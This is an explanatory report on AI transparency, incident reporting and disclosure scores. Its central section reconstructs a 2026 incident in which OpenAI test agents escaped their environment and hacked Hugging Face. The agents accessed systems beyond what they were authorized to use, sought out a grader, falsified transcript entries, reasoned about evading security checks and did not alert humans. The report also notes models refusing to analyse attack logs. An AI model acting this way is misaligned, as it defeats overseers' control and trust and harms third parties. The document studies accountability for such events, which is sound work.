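Reports more than doubled while incidents fell by a quarter. Reports can also fall while incidents rise, so the number of reports alone doesn't show whether a system is getting safer. Deaths are a somewhat better guide because they are harder to overlook, though someone still has to connect the death to the AI system. Growth in use also matters. If the number of loan decisions triples and the number of incidents doubles, each decision is less likely to cause an incident, even though more people have suffered harm.

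A regulator can compare banks' reporting systems by taking incidents she learned about independently and checking how many each bank had already reported. If complaints reveal 20 incidents at each of two banks, and one bank had reported 15 of them while the other had reported 2, the second bank has the worse reporting system, even if it filed fewer reports overall. Ranking banks by their total number of reports would penalize the ones that look hardest for problems.

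## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as a test case

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed the models to do this. To find out what had happened, people needed a timely report, records to examine, reasons, and a way to check the analysis, just as the bank's regulator did.

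### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Saw an agent exchange messages with other agents and saw cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Traced an alert to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
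| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Found that agents had compromised an internal service; testing resumed two days later |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | Locked the agents out, two days after they had broken in |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the attack publicly |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Investigated a new alert and began stopping the tests |
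| 20 July | OpenAI | Connected its own models with the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Told the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators | Published separate reports |
| 5 September | OpenAI | Confirmed a separate episode on a German wiki |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says OpenAI put its question to Hugging Face a day earlier. On either date, OpenAI was asking the victim about an attack by its own models. OpenAI made the connection when the two companies compared their records. Its investigation had found stolen credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack.

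How quickly OpenAI reported the incident depends on when the clock starts:

| Start of the clock | Days until OpenAI told the public |
|---|---|
| OpenAI connects its models with the attack | 1 |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 10 |
| On-call staff let the test continue | 24 |
| A team sees the first warning signs | About 56 |

A company that measured only the time from detection to report could choose the first row and appear to report quickly. The last two rows concern hazards, because the attack on Hugging Face had not happened yet, and the reporting laws described earlier don't require anyone to report a hazard. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The leaders who handled the outage in early July had not understood the significance of what the other team saw in May. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity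 unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

For the first weeks, Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was a better source of information than OpenAI. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared the two companies' accounts on 29 July. OpenAI published its 37-page report four weeks later, on the same day that the outside investigators published 91 pages, according to *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, two of Anthropic's models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face used a Chinese model with downloadable weights instead.

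The German wiki episode came to light differently, through outside researchers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which dates it to the spring. For two months, OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts and exchanged messages. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged this and promised a framework for disclosing such events. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks before they said anything.

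### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack while its own inquiry was still under way. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another research organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spread over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms:

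- **Period.** OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July. This left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
- **Questions.** The two sides agreed on seven, about which models took part, what they did and why. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned repairs.
- **Editing.** OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms. METR states that, apart from redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.
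- **Payment.** METR took none, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. These figures are based on a copy of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down.

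OpenAI had originally planned a single visit of two days. By the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, and they tested how complete the set was. They looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack and found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and could trace a quarter of them, so most of the evidence was missing. It then invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set, in which they traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent. With one failure in 100, up to about 4.7% of messages could still come from missing agents at 95% confidence, which is consistent with METR's estimate that the set covers the agents behind "well over 95%" of the activity. The set still lacked some of those agents' activity.

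The third visit also changed the findings, because METR discovered that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. Auditors therefore can't rely on a log that agents can influence unless they check it against a record the agents can't reach. The chained hashes described earlier would not have revealed the falsifications, because they expose only later changes and these entries were false from the start. The falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is compatible with METR's finding only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR read.

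METR acknowledges other limits. It could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, were also too much for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also behind the other 5% of the agents. METR caught the model making errors and judging the agents too charitably. It found no deliberate deception by the model but doubts that it would have noticed any.

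METR also cared about OpenAI's reaction. It worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It admits that this influenced how it drafted and redacted the report, but it stands by its conclusions.

Zhang Ying argues more broadly, in the Huxiu article *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), that OpenAI's account avoids the question of its safety culture and that a company's review of itself can't replace legal accountability. METR could not fill this gap. The 27 June decision to let the test continue fell within the period it reviewed, but under the agreed questions it had no mandate to ask whether the decision was reasonable.

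### What the agents' reasoning explained

The agents' actions would have been baffling without their written reasoning. Most of the agents already had the answers to the test, yet they attacked another company and went on for days. Their reasoning shows that they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for information about the grader. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

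METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. Asked to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or attempts for about 30%. OpenAI's summary gives a somewhat different impression by calling looking up solutions "a primary driver", although it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the grader. The evidence doesn't show how much each motive contributed. METR had no time to check the classifications carefully and found that many agents had only a vague hope of discovering something useful.

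The agents' reasoning is better evidence of what they knew. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Some declined to take part, but most who had doubts carried on. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried.

The agents' written reasoning deserves to be taken fairly seriously. The operation lasted for days, and METR had argued that models must write down intermediate steps for tasks of that kind. The agents also seemed to assume that the grader would not read their reasoning, so they had little reason to disguise it, and METR found no sign that they did.

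But nobody outside OpenAI can test whether the reasoning was faithful. The obvious experiment, which requires access to the model, would be to run it again, tell half of the agents that no grader will read their transcripts, and see whether they still attack. The reasoning also can't show where the tendency came from. OpenAI reports that similar behaviour became more common during one of the model's training runs and that training sometimes rewarded it. This is plausible, but METR's terms excluded the question.

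### Could anyone repeat the analysis?

Outsiders could not reproduce METR's analysis because they have neither the transcripts nor the model. METR's private report included more than 100 word-for-word excerpts of reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30, and METR had to paraphrase some of the rest. Even METR could not rerun some of its earlier experiments on the full set of transcripts, and after leaving the building it could no longer look up details it was unsure of.

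The only repetition came from OpenAI, which searched for the writers of METR's 15 messages and found six, where METR had found three. Both used the same messages and transcripts, so the difference came from how thoroughly each had searched.

The wiki episode was easier to investigate in one respect, because the agents had left their messages on a third party's website. Researchers could reconstruct what happened without needing OpenAI to give them access.

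### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Herbosch and his co-author Hannes Bastians wrote in the online journal Lawfare that the EU's AI Act required a report. This is compatible with the doubts of Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which concerned three American state laws, of which only California's was in force. OpenAI did disclose the attack to the EU's AI Office.

LawAI's analysis focused on the clause about models that deceive their developer. According to the analysis, the clause's exception for tests arguably didn't apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to elicit deception. It was uncertain whether any deception had occurred, because nobody had said publicly whether the agents tried to hide their actions. The analysis described the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, as the hardest to meet, since the attack had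 injured nobody and done limited financial damage.

METR's findings strengthen the case for deception. The agents had falsified records and often reasoned about evading automated security checks, though they rarely mentioned evading people. The findings are less conclusive about catastrophic risk. They also came from a voluntary investigation, five weeks after OpenAI's first public statement, which supports LawAI's criticism that the duty depends on facts nobody has at first.

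European law has a different weakness. According to The Next Web, the duty applies once a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI says it never intended to release the model chiefly responsible. That would exempt only part of the incident, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, and OpenAI acknowledges that agents running on it copied some private data from Hugging Face. A lawyer could still dispute whether a test version with fewer safeguards counts as the released model.

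The wiki is a harder case, because nobody stole anything and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. OpenAI filed an incident report on it with the Commission, which won't say when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as the Act requires. OpenAI had not formally reported a third case, known as RubyGems, when Euractiv asked.

In addition to relying on reports, the Commission warned on 11 September that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models, according to a spokesman quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*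 (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, reports that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Office asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. These may be the August requests or later ones.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases. If it does, the AI Office can fine a company for supplying incomplete information, a power METR lacked.

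### How a public database records the attack

The AI Incident Database lists the attack as incident 1604, with 12 reports attached. Its date, 11 July, matches OpenAI's account of when the agents broke into Hugging Face, but other details match less well. The editors mention an unidentified "pre-release" model, whereas OpenAI describes a research prototype that it never meant to release. They list Hugging Face's infrastructure among the implicated AI systems, although it was the target. They name only OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties, leaving out the owners of other accounts that the agents used without permission.

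A single entry also can't show that OpenAI's report covers several events, including the compromise of an internal service in June and another attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July. A database that counted each event separately would be hard to match with this one, which could inflate the overlap estimate described earlier.

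## Combining the measures into a score

A bank that has to choose between two loan models may find a dozen separate measures hard to compare and want a single number. Suppose it has turned its measures of each attribute into a score from 0 to 100:

| | Reproducibility | Explainability | Reporting of negative impact | Auditability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 70 |
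| Model B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The averages are equal, but the supplier of model A does not let outsiders examine its data, its records or the model itself, so A's three high scores depend largely on the supplier's own claims.

### Weights and minimums

The bank could give auditability more weight than the other attributes. If auditability has weight *w* and the other three share the rest equally, model A scores

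90(1 − w) + 10w = 90 − 80w

while model B scores 70 whatever the weights. The two tie at w = 0.25. With a weight of 0.10, A wins by 82 to 70, and with a weight of 0.40, B wins by 70 to 58. Nothing about the models determines the right weight, so whoever designs the score can pick the winner.

A minimum is harder to manipulate in this way. If the bank requires at least 50 on every attribute, A fails whatever the weights. A milder option is the geometric mean, which lowers the result when scores are uneven but doesn't exclude anyone. For A it is (90 × 90 × 90 × 10)^(1/4) ≈ 52, and for B it is still 70. A third option is a penalty. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which ranks countries, weights five dimensions equally and then lowers the final score according to a separate indicator on AI systems with unacceptable risks.

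Minimums can also give odd results. If the minimum is 50, a model that scores 50 on all four measures passes, while one that scores 90, 90, 90 and 49 fails, and few of these scores are precise enough for a one-point difference to mean anything. A minimum still seems right for auditability, because high scores on the other measures can't make up for being unable to check the model.

The people affected can help to set both weights and minimums. The two should be set separately, because the attribute that more people consider essential doesn't always get the higher minimum. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), 84% of participants rated human review of a decision as essential, compared with 68% for the model's confidence level, but they set a slightly higher threshold for confidence (8.66 out of 10) than for human review (8.24).

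Königstorfer and colleagues graded the documentation of their 51 papers by setting minimum requirements for each label. Bronze required a paper to cover its data, code and model. Silver also required installation commands, details of the analysis and settings for a deterministic run, and gold required all ten items on the list. Of the papers, 42 received no label, 7 received bronze, 2 received silver and none received gold. An average would have given a more favourable result, because every paper gave at least some details of its analysis and data processing, including those that shared no data, code or model.

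### Self-assessments, levels and catalogues

Most existing tools don't produce one number. *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Karanxha and Ofem, 2025) reviewed 28 studies that proposed or applied a way to evaluate transparency. Checklists were the most common type (nine studies), followed by qualitative assessments of scenarios (five). Nineteen studies referred to legal or ethical frameworks, but few linked their measures to specific duties, so the bank could not tell from a good result on most of them which laws it complies with.

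ALTAI, the EU expert group's checklist, also exists as an online tool. According to the High Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI*, an organisation gets a chart of how well it meets each of the seven requirements, plus recommendations based on some of its answers. The organisation rates its own compliance, the results are confidential, and the group doesn't guarantee that they are right. The tool suits a team that wants to find its weaknesses and will answer honestly. It is no use for comparing suppliers, since each could rate itself generously. The chart also includes auditability only as part of accountability, so a decent accountability score could hide model A's worst score.

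IEEE 7001, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, rates the transparency of autonomous systems separately for different audiences. These include users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each audience has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. For users, the levels are roughly these:

| Level | What the user gets | At the bank |
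|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written information about how the system behaves | A manual for loan officers |
| 2 | Interactive training material | Practice applications |
| 3 | An explanation, on request, of what the system just did | "Why 0.23?" |
| 4 | An answer, on request, about what it would do in another situation | "What if she owed £8,000?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanations that adapt to the user | Comments that suit each officer's experience |

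The standard gives a system separate levels for users and investigators, so a system can reach level 4 for users and level 0 for investigators. This is more informative than an average of 2, which would be wrong for both audiences. The levels are based on the assumption that more explanation is better, which the experiments on overreliance give some reason to doubt.

*Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (2023), by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, divides accountability metrics into three kinds. Process metrics cover what an organisation does, such as assessing risks before launch. Resource metrics cover the tools and frameworks it needs for this, such as software that tracks where data came from. Product metrics cover the results, such as an audit report. The process metrics fill a gap in Siebert and colleagues' quality model. But an organisation still has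 to choose metrics from the catalogue and decide how to combine them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known single score is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It rates companies on what they disclose about their main foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can build products on. A company gets one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it satisfies.

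The original indicators came from the literature on AI transparency. Wan, Klyman and colleagues revised them for the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), after reviewing recent research and consulting outside experts. Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Two researchers score each indicator independently and then settle their disagreements. In 2025 they initially agreed on 89.4% of the scores. Companies can then respond, and that year their responses raised the average score by almost 10 points.

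| Edition | Developers | Average | Range | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 to 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 to 85 | The developers |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14 to 95 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

No two editions are fully comparable, so the 21-point rise in scores and the 17-point fall that followed may not reflect changes in transparency alone. The first two editions used the same indicators, but in 2024 developers wrote their own reports and could include information they had never published. In 2025 Wan and colleagues also changed the indicators. Of these, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones, and 9 stayed the same. Some also became stricter. For example, a vague description of a model's capabilities, such as "text generation", could earn a point before, but now the company has to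 list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

The set of companies also changed, which explains most of the fall. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a drop of 6 points instead of 17. Changes among these nine varied widely, with IBM gaining 31 points and Mistral losing 37.

There is still good evidence that many companies became less open. Seven of the nine scored lower, and some stopped disclosing specific facts, a change that doesn't depend on the scoring system. In 2024, for example, OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither did so in 2025.

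Equal weights cause the same problem here as in the bank's example. Every company got the point for publishing a change log, but none got the point for disclosing how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which an outsider needs to know to judge whether the test results mean anything. A company can make up for not disclosing the overlap by publishing a change log. The Index also covers the four attributes unevenly. Several indicators concern reproducibility, outside evaluation and incident reports, but none covers whether a person can get the reasons for an output. The closest indicator is whether users can see the intermediate text that a model produces before it answers.

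A different list of questions can produce a very different score. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation questions based on the EU's AI Act. Two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models got 31 of 42 points, or 74%, whereas Meta got 31 of 100 in the Index. The Index assessed a later model, Llama 4, for which Meta published no technical report, so the different questions may not explain the whole gap. A transparency score for Meta therefore means little without the name of the model and the list of questions.

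### What a disclosure score misses

Validity, meaning whether the score measures what people take it to measure, is a more basic problem than how to count disclosures. A company can publish a great deal that is false or unintelligible, or that nobody acts on.

Scorers often can't check whether a disclosure is true, or even whether it is still available. Königstorfer and colleagues gave a paper credit for its source code even when the link no longer worked. A true statement can also leave the wrong impression, as METR found with Anthropic's public report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

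Under the 2025 rules, a company can get a point without disclosing the information if it says that it doesn't have it and names whoever does. This is fair to a company that can't know, and outsiders learn where to ask. But Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got full marks for data on how people use its model, although Wan and colleagues say that no company gave detailed statistics on the amount of use.

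Karanxha and Ofem found that methods from software engineering often score documents but seldom test whether the information in them reaches people in a clear and usable form. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, would start by asking whom a disclosure is for and what decision it should inform. New York City's hiring-tool summaries do poorly by that standard because a bad ratio doesn't oblige anyone to act.

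Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the classic case against relying on disclosure in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They list ten limits of transparency, several of which apply directly to scores:

- **Power.** Disclosure changes little if those who see a problem have no means to make the company respond.
- **Concealment.** A company can bury the important facts under a mass of unimportant ones.
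- **Understanding.** Seeing the inside of a system is different from knowing how it works.
- **Time.** A system keeps changing, so a view of it at one moment may soon be out of date.

Ananny and Crawford also object to looking only inside a system. The bank's refusals come from a model, a cut-off, a data supplier and a hurried loan officer, and someone could inspect each part without seeing how they cause harm together. They would hold the whole arrangement accountable, including its people.

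*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) acknowledges much of this. It warns that readers may mistake a transparent company for a responsible one, and that companies may game the score or use transparency to fend off regulation. It recommends using the Index alongside other measures of how companies behave.

### Do public scores change companies?

The main reply to the critics is that public scores get companies to disclose information they would otherwise have withheld. The most direct evidence is in the Index's second edition. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) reports that developers released new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its first model card (a standard summary of a model) for the model under review. The eight developers scored in both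 editions gained 19 points on average, though AI21 Labs gained 50 and OpenAI only 1.

The Index very probably caused many of the disclosures, since the companies published this information after the researchers asked for it. It is less clear how long the effect lasts. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. The companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. Part of that gap reflects the effort companies put into their reports, so a company may lose points simply because it has stopped cooperating.

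Bommasani and colleagues cite two studies of other public ratings. In one, Kogen interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups about a ranking of technology companies on privacy and free expression, and concluded that it had clearly influenced the companies. The other is more persuasive because it has a comparison group, though it covers only five systems. After researchers reported that three face recognition systems were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others, all three improved considerably within about a year. Two systems that the report had not named still had gaps similar to those first found in the other three.

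That second study rated how well the systems worked, not how much their makers disclosed, so it supports public scores in general more than disclosure scores, and it doesn't refute Ananny and Crawford. Companies publish more when someone scores their disclosure, at least for a while, but nobody has shown that the people affected by their models are better off as a result.

A scorer could partly correct for inaccurate disclosures by having an auditor check a random sample of each company's statements against its records. Suppose one company earns 80 points and the auditor confirms 75 of 100 sampled statements, while another earns 70 points and the auditor confirms 95 of 100. Multiplying each score by the share of statements confirmed gives the first company 80 × 0.75 = 60 and the second 70 × 0.95 = 66.5, which reverses their order. The auditor can't do this for companies that withhold their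 records, as the supplier of model A does.
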